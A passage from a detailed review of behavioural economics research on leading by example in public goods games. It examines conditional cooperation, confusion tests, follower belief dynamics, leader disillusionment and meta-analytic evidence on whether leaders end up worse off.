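The value of m had a much clearer effect on what participants gave as leaders, which rose from 3.9 tokens at m = 0.2 to 8.5 at m = 0.8. Cartwright and Lovett note that the greater generosity of conditional cooperators as leaders agrees with a 2012 leader–follower experiment by Gächter, Nosenzo, Renner and Sefton. The effect of m on first contributions may not be general. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, found no significant increase in contributions when they raised the return in games that people played once.

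In the first row of the table, with four players and m at 0.2, a token in the pot is worth only 0.8 tokens to the whole group, so every contribution makes the group poorer. Even so, nearly half of the followers were conditional cooperators. Cartwright and Lovett don't consider this irrational, because the leader's token has given the follower 0.2 and the follower may want to return the favour. But one would also expect this behaviour from people who hadn't understood the game.

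In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) varied the incentives and classed roughly one quarter of participants as strong conditional cooperators. These people matched others only when matching made the group better off overall, which neither confusion nor a simple dislike of unequal earnings would explain. Cartwright and Lovett used a much looser test, counting anyone whose schedule rose reliably. There may be a core of people who match deliberately, and a larger number whose rising schedules are weaker evidence of this.

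### Do people also match computers?

The most serious objection to the strategy method is that the table may produce the pattern it measures. Participants enter a response to each of 21 possible contributions by others, so someone unsure of the rules may infer that the right answer depends on the row. Many participants do believe that their most profitable contribution depends on what the others give, although in this game it is always zero.

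One way to test this is to replace the other players with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found the same types of player in games with computers as in games with people (*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*). The early tests with the strategy method were small, so Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) had 845 people in Lausanne fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers (*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*). The researchers told participants that the computers would choose at random and that nobody else would earn anything from the computer game. Participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were playing only with a computer.

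| | Human partners | Computer partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average entry, as a share of the endowment | 34% | 30% |

Only 7 per cent of participants matched people and gave computers nothing, which is what a fair-minded person who understood the game should do. Another 65 per cent matched both people and computers. The criterion for the 7 per cent is strict, since it excludes anyone who matched people closely and computers loosely, but the average amounts given to people and to computers also hardly differed. Some participants received a table already filled in with zeros, and 58 per cent of them changed it to give computers more when the computers gave more.

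Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin accept that habit could explain some of this, since people who return favours all their lives may do it without thinking, even to a machine. But they argue that such a habit would distort one-time games between strangers just as much, so the tables still wouldn't measure a deliberate wish for fairness. Whether followers match out of habit or by mistake matters to a leader, because a habit would probably survive outside the laboratory, whereas a mistake about the payoffs should fade as followers notice what giving costs them.

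That kind of learning could also explain why contributions fall. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated two kinds of information that Neugebauer and colleagues had combined. Some players saw their own earnings, some saw what their groupmates gave, and some saw both. Contributions fell most when players saw their earnings, whether or not they also saw what others gave. Burton-Chellew and West reached the same conclusion from 237 public goods games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*.

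Other evidence suggests that learning isn't the whole explanation. In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) compared the standard game with one in which players had only limited information, and found that simple learning couldn't produce the pattern of contributions that economists attribute to conditional cooperators. Fischbacher and Gächter point to an older result by Andreoni, who restarted the game after contributions had fallen and saw them recover. If people had stopped giving only because they learned that it loses money, they would have had no reason to start again.

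If confusion caused the matching, clearer instructions should reduce it. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group. This had no significant effect on their schedules, or on their contributions and guesses in a repeated game.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required participants to answer ten control questions correctly before they could play. By the researchers' own test, only 2.5 per cent misunderstood the game in one study and 4 per cent in the other. Participants treated people and computers significantly differently.

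Two published letters disputed the conclusion. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that 74 per cent of participants in the second study failed the question that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West used. That question asked whether the best amount to give depends on what the others give. Wang and colleagues' question gave the others' total contribution as 30 and asked how much to give to earn the most. Anyone who understands the game should get both right. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people know the answer when they are given the others' total, but think that in the game itself their own choice can influence the others within the round.

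In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell whether the extra training reduced confusion. They also noted that people still gave substantial amounts to the computers. In a reply to Strømland and colleagues, Wang and colleagues argued that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. This advice is sensible for new experiments, but it doesn't settle how much of the matching in the old ones was a mistake.

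The error that Strømland and colleagues describe should matter less for followers, who choose after the leader's contribution is fixed. Followers may still believe, wrongly, that matching the leader earns them the most. The shares of conditional cooperators in these experiments, which range from 42 to 76 per cent with human partners, therefore probably overstate how many people match out of fairness. In a single round, followers' reasons for matching make no difference to the leader's earnings as long as they give the same amount.

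### When the leader is the one who gave more

All these tables record how people respond to contributions others have already made, not how someone who went first responds to getting less back. Even the leaders in Kent had no second decision after falling behind.

The followers' schedule may not predict how leaders respond when followers give less than they do. Suppose a leader gives 15 tokens and the followers give 10. On the average line from Zurich, a person facing others who give 10 gives 5.2, so a leader who followed that line would cut their contribution by almost two thirds in the next round. But the students who produced the line were responding to amounts they couldn't change, in a game that was about to end. A leader with rounds still to play knows that followers will react to the next contribution, which is a reason to cut back less. A leader might also cut back more, because it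 may hurt more when followers fall short of the leader's example than when people give little anyway.

The repeated games in Zurich and Bari come closer, since players saw what others had given and could respond. In Bari they also faced the same partners again. But everyone in those games chose at the same time, so when one player gave more than the rest, the others weren't declining to match an example they had seen.

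## Experiments with the same leader over many rounds

A leader who keeps the role for a whole session sees in every round how far the others followed, and then chooses again. In Gächter and Renner's experiment in Erfurt, each of the 12 groups with a leader kept the same one for all ten rounds.

In every round, participants also guessed how much others would give, a step no earlier study of leading by example had included. Leaders guessed the three followers' average contribution. Each follower saw the leader's contribution and then guessed the other two followers' average contribution. A guess within half a token of the actual average earned 20 points, as much as a player got for keeping the whole endowment. A worse guess earned 10 points divided by the size of the error.

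Having a leader didn't help these groups. Members gave 9.64 tokens on average with a leader and 10.24 without one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Followers gave 1.63 tokens less than their leaders, so leaders gave about 10.9 tokens and followers about 9.2. Excluding payments for guesses, a leader earned about 24.6 points a round, a follower 26.2, and a player in a leaderless group 26.1. These leaders earned slightly less than people who had no leader, unlike leaders in most of the studies that Eichenseer pooled. The difference was small, however. A point was worth two cents, so a leader earned about 33 cents less than each follower over ten rounds, in a session that paid participants €6 on average.

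### Followers watch one another

Followers guessed that the other followers would give about 10 tokens, roughly 0.9 less than the leader had given, and then gave 0.77 tokens less than they had guessed. About half of the gap between leaders and followers therefore came from followers doubting that others would match the leader, and the other half from followers giving a little less than they expected others to give.

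In the first round, followers could base their decisions only on the leader's contribution. Leaders gave between 5 and 20 tokens, and when they gave more, followers expected more of one another and also contributed more. The pattern was the same in the last round, when followers could no longer gain anything by keeping the leader generous.

From the second round on, followers also knew what the group had done before. Gächter and Renner estimated how they combined this information:

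follower's guess = 0.373 × leader's contribution + 0.519 × other followers' last contribution + 0.087 × own last guess + 0.010

One more token from the leader raised a follower's guess of what the other followers would give by 0.37 tokens, and one more token from those followers in the previous round raised it by 0.52. In groups without a leader, one more token from the others in the previous round raised a player's guess by 0.63, and one more token in the player's own previous guess raised it by 0.33. Followers thus seem to have used the leader's example mainly in place of their own earlier guesses, and they relied on one another's past contributions almost as much as people without a leader did. The estimate for followers oddly lists 432 observations, which matches all 48 group members over nine rounds, while the 36 followers alone would account for only 324.

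People who made the same guess about what others would give gave about the same amount themselves, whether or not they had a leader. Gächter and Renner conclude that leaders influence followers largely by changing what they expect of each other. The guesses can't fully establish this, because people often assume that others are like themselves. A follower who has already decided to give 12 tokens out of respect for the leader may guess that the others will give 12 too.

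### Can a leader repair a bad start?

The published version of the study, Gächter and Renner's *Leaders as role models and 'belief managers' in social dilemmas* (2018), describes how followers' expectations depend on past rounds in a way the leader "can hardly correct". For example, if followers gave little in round three, they expect little of each other in round four, even if the leader suddenly gives a lot.

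Their estimates can be used to work out how hard the correction would be. Besides the equation for guesses, they estimated one for contributions:

follower's contribution = 0.641 × guess + 0.361 × own last contribution − 0.707

Suppose the leader and followers have all been giving 5 tokens and expecting 5 from each other. The leader can keep giving 5 or raise it to 20 and stay there. Applying the two equations round by round gives the following results.

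| Round after the change | Followers give if leader stays at 5 | Followers give if leader moves to 20 | Leader's gain or loss from moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.2 | 7.8 | −4.7 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 10.1 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 11.8 | +1.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 13.0 | +3.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 13.9 | +4.3 |

In the first round, the leader gives 20 tokens and each follower gives less than 8. For every token the leader adds, a follower adds only 0.24, below the break-even slope of 0.5. By the fifth round, a follower adds 0.74, and the leader has recovered the early losses. On these numbers, a leader can recover from a bad start, but needs about five rounds to profit and must accept an initial gap of more than 12 tokens.

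The calculation extends the equations to a jump that few leaders are likely to have tried. It also treats the estimated weights as causes, which they may not be. But it shows that a leader who judges the effort by how followers respond in the first round will give up too early.

Groups with a higher average contribution in round one also tended to have a higher average over the other nine rounds, which is further evidence of path dependence. The rank correlation was 0.70 in leaderless groups and 0.56 in groups with a leader, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). With 12 groups of each kind, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance. But if leaders were unusually bound by a poor start, we would expect the first round to predict later rounds better in groups with a leader, and the correlation there was slightly weaker.

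### Why the leaders gave less

Gächter and Renner attribute the fall in leaders' contributions to a feeling of being exploited. They recommend that leaders be "thick-skinned" and resist the temptation to give in when followers fall short.

Gächter and Renner measured contributions and guesses, but they didn't ask leaders how they felt or test whether leaders cut back more after a larger shortfall. They inferred how leaders felt from leaders earning less than followers and giving less over time. The 2014 paper mentions a companion paper with a series of experiments on the leader's curse, but lists it as still in preparation.

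Fading optimism could produce the same decline. Leaders generally gave about what they expected the followers to give, or somewhat more. In rounds where leaders gave exactly what they expected from the followers, a typical leader expected more than the followers gave. A leader who expects 12 tokens, gives 12 and sees the followers give 10 might expect and give 11 next time. Contributions would then fall even if the leader didn't feel exploited, because the leader is learning what the followers are like, much as players without a leader did in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment.

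The guesses also provide some evidence against resentment. Towards the end, leaders gave more than they expected to get from the followers. People who mainly wanted to avoid being exploited would have aimed to give no more than they expected in return.

However, a leader's guess depends on the leader's own contribution. Leaders entered their contribution first and their guess below it on the same screen. A resentful leader who decides to give 6 tokens instead of 12 should also expect less from the followers, since followers respond to the leader. Resentment would then lower both the contribution and the guess.

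The approaching end of the game is a third possible cause. According to the two estimated equations, if the leader gives one extra token in a single round, each follower gives 0.24 tokens more in that round, 0.19 more in the next and 0.14 more in the one after. The leader needs a total of 0.5 from each follower to break even, and the total passes that only in the third of these rounds. A leader who knew this and cared only about money would give everything through round eight and nothing in rounds nine and ten.

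Some leaders gave nothing in the last round, but at least four of the 12 still gave between 12 and 18 tokens. On average, leaders were also giving more than they expected from the followers, rather than taking advantage of them at the last minute. The end of the game may explain what a few leaders did, but it doesn't explain a gradual decline very well.

Gächter and Renner also use the leaders' withdrawal to explain why groups with a leader gave no more than groups without one. If this explanation is right, groups should have given more when their leaders kept up their own contributions. The experiment didn't require any leader to do this, so it can't show whether groups would have given more.

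### A longer game with a better result

Levati, Werner Güth, Matthias Sutter and Eline van der Heijden used groups of four and m = 0.4, as Gächter and Renner did, but gave players 25 tokens a round and had them play 16 rounds. Here groups with a leader did contribute more than groups without one, especially when the leader could exclude a member from the group. Followers were guided by the leader's contribution but consistently gave less, so the leader's curse appeared even though having a leader raised contributions.

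The results of the two experiments may differ by chance, because each had few groups. The longer game may also have mattered, since it gave leaders more rounds to benefit from a generous start. Asking for a guess before every outcome could have changed how Gächter and Renner's participants played, perhaps by reminding leaders each time how much followers might let them down. Across studies, leadership usually raises contributions, so the Erfurt result is the less typical of the two.

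Levati and co-authors' finding that fixed and rotating leaders did about equally well is also mild evidence against a strong disillusionment effect. A fixed leader bears the burden of going first in every round, whereas members of a rotating group share it. If that burden wore leaders down, we would expect groups with a fixed leader to give less. The evidence is only mild because a fixed leader can also build a reputation, which a rotating leader can't, and the two effects could cancel out.

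### Leaders who couldn't withdraw

Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) found a far larger gap between leader and followers in *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*. They wanted to know whether a country that cuts its emissions alone inspires others to do the same. In their experiment, twelve groups of five played ten rounds with a leader and ten without.

In a public bad game, players start from the harmful option. Each player divided 20 tokens between two projects. A token in the harmful project paid its owner 0.7 but cost every member of the group 0.1, including the owner. A token in the harmless project paid its owner 0.4 and cost nobody anything. Moving a token to the harmless project cost a player 0.2 and saved each of the other four 0.1. This is a public goods game in reverse, with m at one third and a break-even slope of 0.5. For consistency, "giving" a token here means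 putting it in the harmless project.

Leaders gave about 85 per cent of their tokens and followers about a quarter of theirs, but the leaders hadn't chosen to be so generous. In its account of a parallel experiment, *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2000) mentions that the leaders had secret instructions to put no more than 6 tokens in the harmful project. They put in 3 on average. Their giving therefore doesn't show that people will go on setting an example for ten rounds when hardly anyone matches it.

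The parallel experiment used the same game with nine groups of Norwegian business students, whose leaders chose freely. Each group played twice, once with the leader facing the same costs as everyone else, and once with the leader's return on the harmless project raised so that giving cost the leader nothing. The table below shows average contributions out of 20 tokens. The first two rows come from Moxnes and van der Heijden's groups.

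| | Leader gives | Followers give | Followers' slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No leader | – | 2.6 | – |
| Leader under secret instructions | 17.0 | about 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Leader chooses freely, same costs as followers | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.28 |
| Leader chooses freely, giving costs the leader nothing | 7.7 | 3.7 | 0.15 |

The researchers secretly told the leader what range to contribute within, so the experiment can't show whether leaders withdraw. It is better than most for studying followers, because their behaviour can't have caused the leader's high contributions. Followers put 13 per cent less into the harmful project than they did without a leader.

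On these averages, the leader recovered less than a third of the cost of setting the example from the followers' response. A player earned about 4.5 tokens a round without a leader. With a leader, each follower earned about 6.2 and the leader about 2.5.

These leaders couldn't give up, but the followers' contributions still declined. Van der Heijden and Moxnes report that investment in the harmful project rose by about 0.44 tokens a round in the experiment with instructed leaders, close to the 0.40 they estimated for groups whose leaders chose freely. So contributions can fall even when the leader doesn't withdraw, and having a leader who isn't easily discouraged may not prevent it. The result also casts doubt on the repair calculation above, in which followers kept giving more as long as the leader stayed generous.

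The 14 studies that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled include Moxnes and van der Heijden's experiment, so some of the leaders in their comparison had been told not to cut back. This would tend to hide any withdrawal. The bias is probably small, because at most 12 of the 248 groups with a leader in the pooled data come from this experiment. Eisenkopf and Kölpin also list the experiment as having three players per group, but Moxnes and van der Heijden report five.

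### Leaders with nothing to save

The leaders who chose freely and had the same costs as their followers began generously. Van der Heijden and Moxnes report that leaders in their experiment contributed an average of about 9.3 tokens in the first round. Over the whole game, leaders with ordinary costs averaged only 4.1 tokens, hardly more than their followers. They gave more than their followers in five groups and less in the other four, so on average the leader's curse almost disappeared.

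This looks like disillusionment, though a leader trying to maximise earnings might have done the same. Followers gave only 0.28 tokens more for each extra token from the leader, so leaders lost money by setting an example. In the model that fitted the data best, followers treated the leader's first contribution as a standard for the rest of the game and adjusted only partly when the leader later departed from it. With such followers, a leader would earn the most by giving about 9 tokens in the first round and nothing afterwards. Leaders who gave everything after the first round would have lost 29 per cent of their earnings. The participants couldn't have known these figures, but they could have noticed that giving more reduced their earnings.

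When giving was free for the leader, that reasoning no longer applied. The leader's earnings depended only on what the followers did, so if followers responded at all, the leader gained by giving all 20 tokens. Leaders gave more than their followers in all nine groups, but they gave only 7.7 tokens on average, and their contributions fell over the rounds. Van der Heijden and Moxnes thought leaders often seemed to be punishing the followers by investing heavily in the harmful project, especially in the last rounds.

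Of the evidence from fixed leaders, this comes closest to showing that leaders give less because their followers let them down. These leaders saved nothing by withholding tokens, so neither greed nor learning about the cost of giving can explain the decline.

Van der Heijden and Moxnes suggest that leaders may instead have been playing the way people usually play such games. In the last round, the leader had no later decisions by followers to influence, and a leader with no money at stake may have picked a number without much thought. Some leaders may also not have understood that giving cost them nothing.

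It is also unclear whether the leaders earned less than the followers. With the returns that van der Heijden and Moxnes describe, the average leader would have earned about 5.5 tokens a round and the average follower 5.1. But their printed formula for the leader's earnings has a constant 4 tokens lower than those returns imply, which would leave the leader with only 1.5. If the higher figure is right, leaders were punishing people who earned slightly less than they did, and would have been objecting to poor cooperation rather than unequal pay.

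Followers responded less to an example that cost the leader nothing, with a slope of 0.15 compared with 0.28 at the usual cost, though the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level. *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment* (2011), which also varied the leader's costs in a public bad game, found that the same example had more influence when it cost the leader more. It also found signs that a leader's influence has a limit and may weaken over time.

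Followers in van der Heijden and Moxnes's groups seem to have become less willing to give before the leaders did. Followers gave 2.5 tokens less on average in the second of their two games than in the first, a significant drop, while leaders' contributions didn't change significantly. The comparison is rough because the leader's costs changed between the games, and six groups played them in one order and three in the other.

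### Testing disillusionment directly

If disappointing followers make leaders withdraw, leaders should cut back more after a large shortfall than after a small one. Neither Gächter and Renner nor van der Heijden and Moxnes estimated this relationship. Both modelled how followers respond to leaders in some detail, but reported leaders' behaviour mainly as averages and trends. In its simplest form, the missing estimate would be:

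change in leader's contribution = constant − w × (leader's last contribution − followers' last average)

Here w is the fraction of the gap that the leader closes each round, as in the unravelling model.

Gächter and Renner did not separate leaders' loss of optimism from their dislike of being exploited, but they had the data to try, because they asked leaders in every round to guess what followers would give. Suppose a leader gives 15 tokens, expects the followers to give 13 and sees them give 10. The leader expected 2 tokens of the 5-token shortfall and was surprised by the other 3. A leader who is only losing optimism should react just to the surprise, while one who hates being exploited should also react to the expected part, since each token of it costs just as much. The estimate would also have to account separately for the number of rounds left, since some leaders may stop giving because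 the game is ending.

Even this would be imprecise, because the 108 observations (nine changes for each of twelve leaders) come from only 12 independent groups. A leader's reaction to surprise could also reflect either disappointment or a conclusion that followers don't respond enough to make leading profitable.

A leader may also give less after a large shortfall without reacting to it. For example, a leader who usually gives 12 tokens, whatever the followers do, might give 18 in one round on a whim. The shortfall in that round would be unusually large, and the leader would go back to 12 in the next. The equation would count this drop as a reaction to the shortfall. Comparing leaders who gave the same amount but whose followers gave different amounts reduces the problem, though these leaders may also differ in what happened in earlier rounds.

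An experimenter could avoid this problem by controlling the followers, as Moxnes and van der Heijden controlled the leaders. Leaders would be randomly assigned followers who match either 90 or 60 per cent of what the leader gives. With four players and m at 0.4, leaders would earn more by giving at either rate. Those who understood this and cared only about money would give the same amount in both cases until the end. If giving fell faster among leaders whose followers matched 60 per cent, that would suggest those leaders were disappointed or hadn't yet worked out that giving earned them more.

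## What pooled data show about the gap and the decline

Experiments with a dozen groups are too small to show whether leaders cut their contributions faster than followers do. Two meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of earlier ones, cover far more groups. Eichenseer pooled the results reported in papers on leading by example, including variants in which the leader can punish or reward. Eisenkopf and Kölpin instead asked researchers for their raw data, which let them compare each follower's contribution with what that follower's leader had just given.

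Eisenkopf and Kölpin began with 251 search results in early 2020. They dropped theoretical papers and studies of other kinds of game, followed up references and asked a mailing list of experimental economists for unpublished work, ending up with 48 studies. They then narrowed these to the 20 that used the standard game, picked at least some leaders at random and kept the same groups throughout. Fifteen teams sent data, but one sent only averages, so the pooled data cover 14 studies.

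The 14 studies contain 248 groups with a leader, and 11 of them also contain leaderless groups, 179 in all.

### The gap between leaders and followers

On average, leaders gave 59.6 per cent of their endowment, followers 47.8 per cent and players in leaderless groups 37.9 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the games, Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that having a leader raises the average contribution by 11 percentage points.

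The matching ratio in these data is 0.80, almost the same as the 0.79 that Eichenseer found. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, which makes their agreement less informative. Leaders gave more than followers in all 14 studies, so the gap doesn't depend on a few unusual ones. Its size depends somewhat on Moxnes and van der Heijden's experiment, in which leaders had secret instructions to give a lot and followers gave only 29 per cent as much. Without that experiment, the ratio would be 0.84 and the gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to 9.

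Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates of the matching slope run from 0.68 to 0.71, lower than the ratio because followers also give a little whatever the leader does. In the simplest estimate, that fixed amount is 0.089 of the endowment, which is 0.149 of the average leader's contribution of 0.596. Adding the slope of 0.676 gives a ratio of about 0.83. The actual ratio is slightly lower because this estimate is for groups with a fixed leader, and followers gave less when the leader changed between rounds. So roughly 15 points of the 80 per cent do not depend on how much the leader gives.

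A visible example might also make contributions within a group more similar. Eisenkopf and Kölpin found that the standard deviation of contributions within a group in each round was about 19 percentage points without a leader and 2 to 3 points lower with one. They add that the effect vanishes if they leave out either of two studies, but their checks weaken the finding less than this suggests. Without Levati and co-authors' study, two of the three estimates remain significant. The check without Eisenkopf and Walter (2021) seems to measure variation in tokens rather than as a share of the endowment, so experiments with 100 tokens dominate the result.

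### Whether leaders end up worse off

The averages above give a rough idea of whether leaders would have been better off in a group without a leader. In a group of four with m at 0.4, the average leader keeps 0.404 of the endowment and receives 0.812 from the pot (0.4 × (0.596 + 3 × 0.478)).

| | Earnings per unit of endowment |
| --- | --- |
| Leader | 1.22 |
| Follower | 1.33 |
| Player without a leader | 1.23 |

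On these figures, leaders earn about as much as people who have no leader, and followers get nearly all the benefit of the leader's example. These earnings come from putting the pooled averages into the payoff formula for one game, although the studies behind the averages used different group sizes and values of m. Neither meta-analysis reports the earnings.

It is fairer to compare the leaders in each study with leaderless players in the same study. Eisenkopf and Kölpin list the average contributions for every study, and the same formula converts them into earnings. The table below weights each study by its number of groups. It leaves out Moxnes and van der Heijden, whose leaders weren't free to choose, and Yu and Kocher (2020), whose players received different returns from the same pot.

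| Game | Comparisons | Leader | Follower | Player without a leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 players, m = 0.5 | 3 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| 4 players, m = 0.4 | 5 | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| 6 players, m = 0.5 | 1 | 2.34 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 6 players, m = 0.2 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.14 |

Leaders were better off than leaderless players in all three comparisons that used groups of three. They were worse off in six of the other seven, though in one of those six the difference was tiny. The first calculation showed a near tie because it mixed different games. Leaderless groups of three gave much less than leaderless groups of four, which lowered the pooled average.

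Eichenseer's conclusion that leaders are usually no worse off is based on a different set of studies. These simple averages have not been tested for significance, but they suggest that the conclusion depends on the game. It may also depend on the laboratory, since Eisenkopf wrote or co-wrote all three studies with groups of three. The row for four players may include the same 14 leaderless groups twice, because the groups listed for Levati and co-authors and for Rivas and Sutter (2011) match in number, average and spread.

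A newer experiment produced a result in the same direction as the one in the row for four players. Zhang, Elvis and colleagues (2024), in *Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?*, had groups of four play 32 rounds with 20 tokens each and m set to 0.4. The computer picked a new leader from the group in every round.

| | Contribution | Earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 11.9 | 20.3 |
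| Follower | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| Player without a leader | 4.7 | 22.8 |

Followers gave barely half as much as the leader, and leaders earned hardly more than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had given anything. But the role moved between group members, so the same people spent most rounds as followers. Averaged over both roles, they earned 24.6 tokens a round, more than people in leaderless groups. A leader who keeps the role has no rounds as a follower to raise their average earnings.

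### Larger groups

Leaders of larger groups have more followers to influence, and Eisenkopf and Kölpin find that leaders give about 10 percentage points more for each additional group member. Followers give about 6 points more per additional member, but that increase isn't significant when one of the studies with groups of six is excluded.

Followers also respond less closely to the leader as the group grows. One of Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates implies a matching slope of about 0.75 in groups of three, 0.68 in groups of four and 0.54 in groups of six. Whether this hurts the leader depends on m. With m at 0.5, a leader who gives one more token gains 0.25 tokens in a group of three and 0.85 in a group of six, because the five followers together add more than the two would, even though each responds less. With m at 0.2, a leader in a group of six loses 0.26 tokens by giving one more. Leaders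 in Sahin, Eckel and Komai's (2015) experiment, which used those payoffs, still gave 86 per cent of their endowment.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing different experiments, which also varied in other respects. The exception is Eisenkopf and Kölpin's own experiment, which had groups of three and six, with m at 0.5 in both.

| Share of endowment given | Groups of three | Groups of six |
| --- | --- | --- |
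| Players without a leader | 38% | 77% |
| Leaders | 55% | 85% |
| Followers | 51% | 70% |

In groups of three, having a leader raised everyone's contributions, and leaders gave only slightly more than followers. Groups of six already contributed so much without a leader that there was little room for improvement. When they had one, followers gave less than players in leaderless groups, and the gap between leader and followers was four times as large as in groups of three. There were only 20 groups of six, 11 with a leader and nine without, so the apparent harm from having a leader may be due to chance.

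### Leaders and followers cut back together

If leaders cut back because they feel exploited, as Gächter and Renner believed, their contributions might fall faster than followers'. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimated how contributions changed from round to round and whether the change differed for leaders. The table gives their results in percentage points of the endowment per round. The first two rows use the 11 studies that had leaderless groups, and the others use all 14.

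| | No adjustment | Adjusted for the game | Adjusted for the game and the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in leaderless groups | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Change in groups with a leader | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Change among followers | −0.23 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Leaders' change minus followers' | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Standard error of that difference | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The adjusted columns show the trend more accurately. Only the longer experiments have rounds 11 to 20, and people in those experiments gave more, which makes the decline look smaller than it is in the unadjusted columns. After adjustment, followers with an endowment of 20 tokens give about 0.14 tokens less each round, or 1.3 tokens less by round ten. Leaders' contributions fall at almost the same rate.

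None of the three differences between leaders and followers is close to significant, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a large difference. In the first column, which is the least favourable to Eisenkopf and Kölpin, the 95 per cent range extends to about −0.33 points a round. At that rate, leaders would lose only about 3 points relative to followers over ten rounds, and they begin roughly 10 points ahead.

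That precision also allows a test of the simple unravelling model, in which followers respond to the leader in the same way every round and the leader keeps adjusting towards them. With a slope of 0.68, followers' contributions can fall by 0.7 points a round only if the leader's fall by about 1.03. Leaders' contributions would then fall 0.33 points a round faster than followers', a difference outside the 95 per cent range in both adjusted columns. In the unadjusted column, the model predicts a difference of about −0.11, close to the estimate of −0.08, so the evidence against the model depends on the adjustment being sound.

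If the adjusted figures are right, followers must be cutting back partly for reasons other than the fall in the leader's contribution. That fall, 0.7 points a round, would lower followers' contributions by about 0.5 points, but they also fall by 0.7. This leaves 0.2 points a round unexplained, or more if the true response to the leader is weaker than 0.68.

### What a parallel decline leaves open

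Leaders could be reacting to their followers even if they cut back no faster than the followers do. Suppose followers give 0.2 tokens less each round for reasons of their own. Their leader starts 2 tokens above them and responds to each cut by lowering the next contribution by the same amount. From the followers' second cut onwards, both contributions fall at the same rate and the gap stays at 2.2 tokens. A comparison of the two rates would find no difference, even though each of the leader's cuts is a response to the followers.

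Leaders' and followers' contributions would also decline in parallel if followers copied the leader's cuts, or if both ignored each other and learned that giving loses money. The parallel decline is therefore consistent with leaders becoming disillusioned but doesn't establish it. It is evidence against the idea that the leader, who has the worst deal in the group, gives up well before the others.

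A second check is to compare groups with and without a leader. The table shows that contributions fall about 0.5 points a round more slowly in groups with a leader. They should fall faster if leading wore people down and followers gave less as leaders withdrew. But the slower decline depends on Eisenkopf and Walter's study, which supplies 80 of the 369 groups in the comparison. Without it, the difference shrinks to 0.2 or 0.3 points and is no longer significant. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021) acknowledged in the main text of their working paper that the finding "is not robust against all specifications", and the published version reports the problem in a footnote.

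That footnote also describes the effect of leadership on the level of contributions as still highly significant without the study. The paper's own estimates are weaker than that. The unadjusted effect of 10.6 points is highly significant, but the adjusted effects of 6.9 and 6.0 points are significant only at the 5 and 10 per cent levels. Groups with a leader still give more, and as far as anyone can tell, their contributions fall no faster than those of leaderless groups.

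The comparison between leaders and followers is more robust. It hardly changes when Eisenkopf and Kölpin drop the three studies without leaderless groups, and they don't mention any single study whose removal changes it.

A bigger weakness is that some experiments changed the leader between rounds. In those groups, the leader in round ten may never have led before, and so has not yet been disappointed by followers. The estimates allow for lower overall contributions in groups with changing leaders, but use the same time trend for them as for groups with fixed leaders. If only fixed leaders become disillusioned, pooling the two kinds of group would understate the effect.

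The samples are also narrow. Thirteen of the 14 studies took place in Europe, ten of them in Germany, and Eisenkopf and Kölpin themselves call for more diverse samples. Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which paid participants in Chinese yuan, suggests that the matching ratio may be quite different elsewhere, but followers could also have responded weakly because the leader changed every round. Average contributions under a leader in that experiment varied greatly over the 32 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues thought the constant change of leader might be the reason.

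An average decline of 0.7 points a round describes few groups well if some collapse while others hold steady. In Eisenkopf and Walter's groups with a leader, the average contribution was 50 per cent of the endowment, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points between groups. If groups were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the standard deviation would be 29, so many groups must have been close to full cooperation or close to none. The leader may have given up first in some of the failed groups and the followers in others, and these differences would cancel out in a comparison of average rates of decline.

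The raw data contain 3,692 decisions by leaders and could show which happened, but Eisenkopf and Kölpin didn't estimate how leaders respond to a shortfall.

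## Whether people agree to lead again

An assigned leader can't resign, but when players choose before each round whether to lead, a disappointed leader can let somebody else go first. Some experiments gave players that choice, while others shared the burden of leading among several people or gave the group a fresh start.

### When anyone can go first

Rivas and Sutter (2008), in *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, let members of four-person groups in Jena volunteer to lead. Each player had 25 tokens a round, and m was 0.4. During the first 60 seconds of a round, anyone could contribute, and the other three saw that contribution before choosing their own. If nobody contributed in that time, everyone contributed simultaneously. They then imposed the same pattern of leaders on new groups, so if member 3 had volunteered in round five, member 3 of the matched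 group had to go first in round five.

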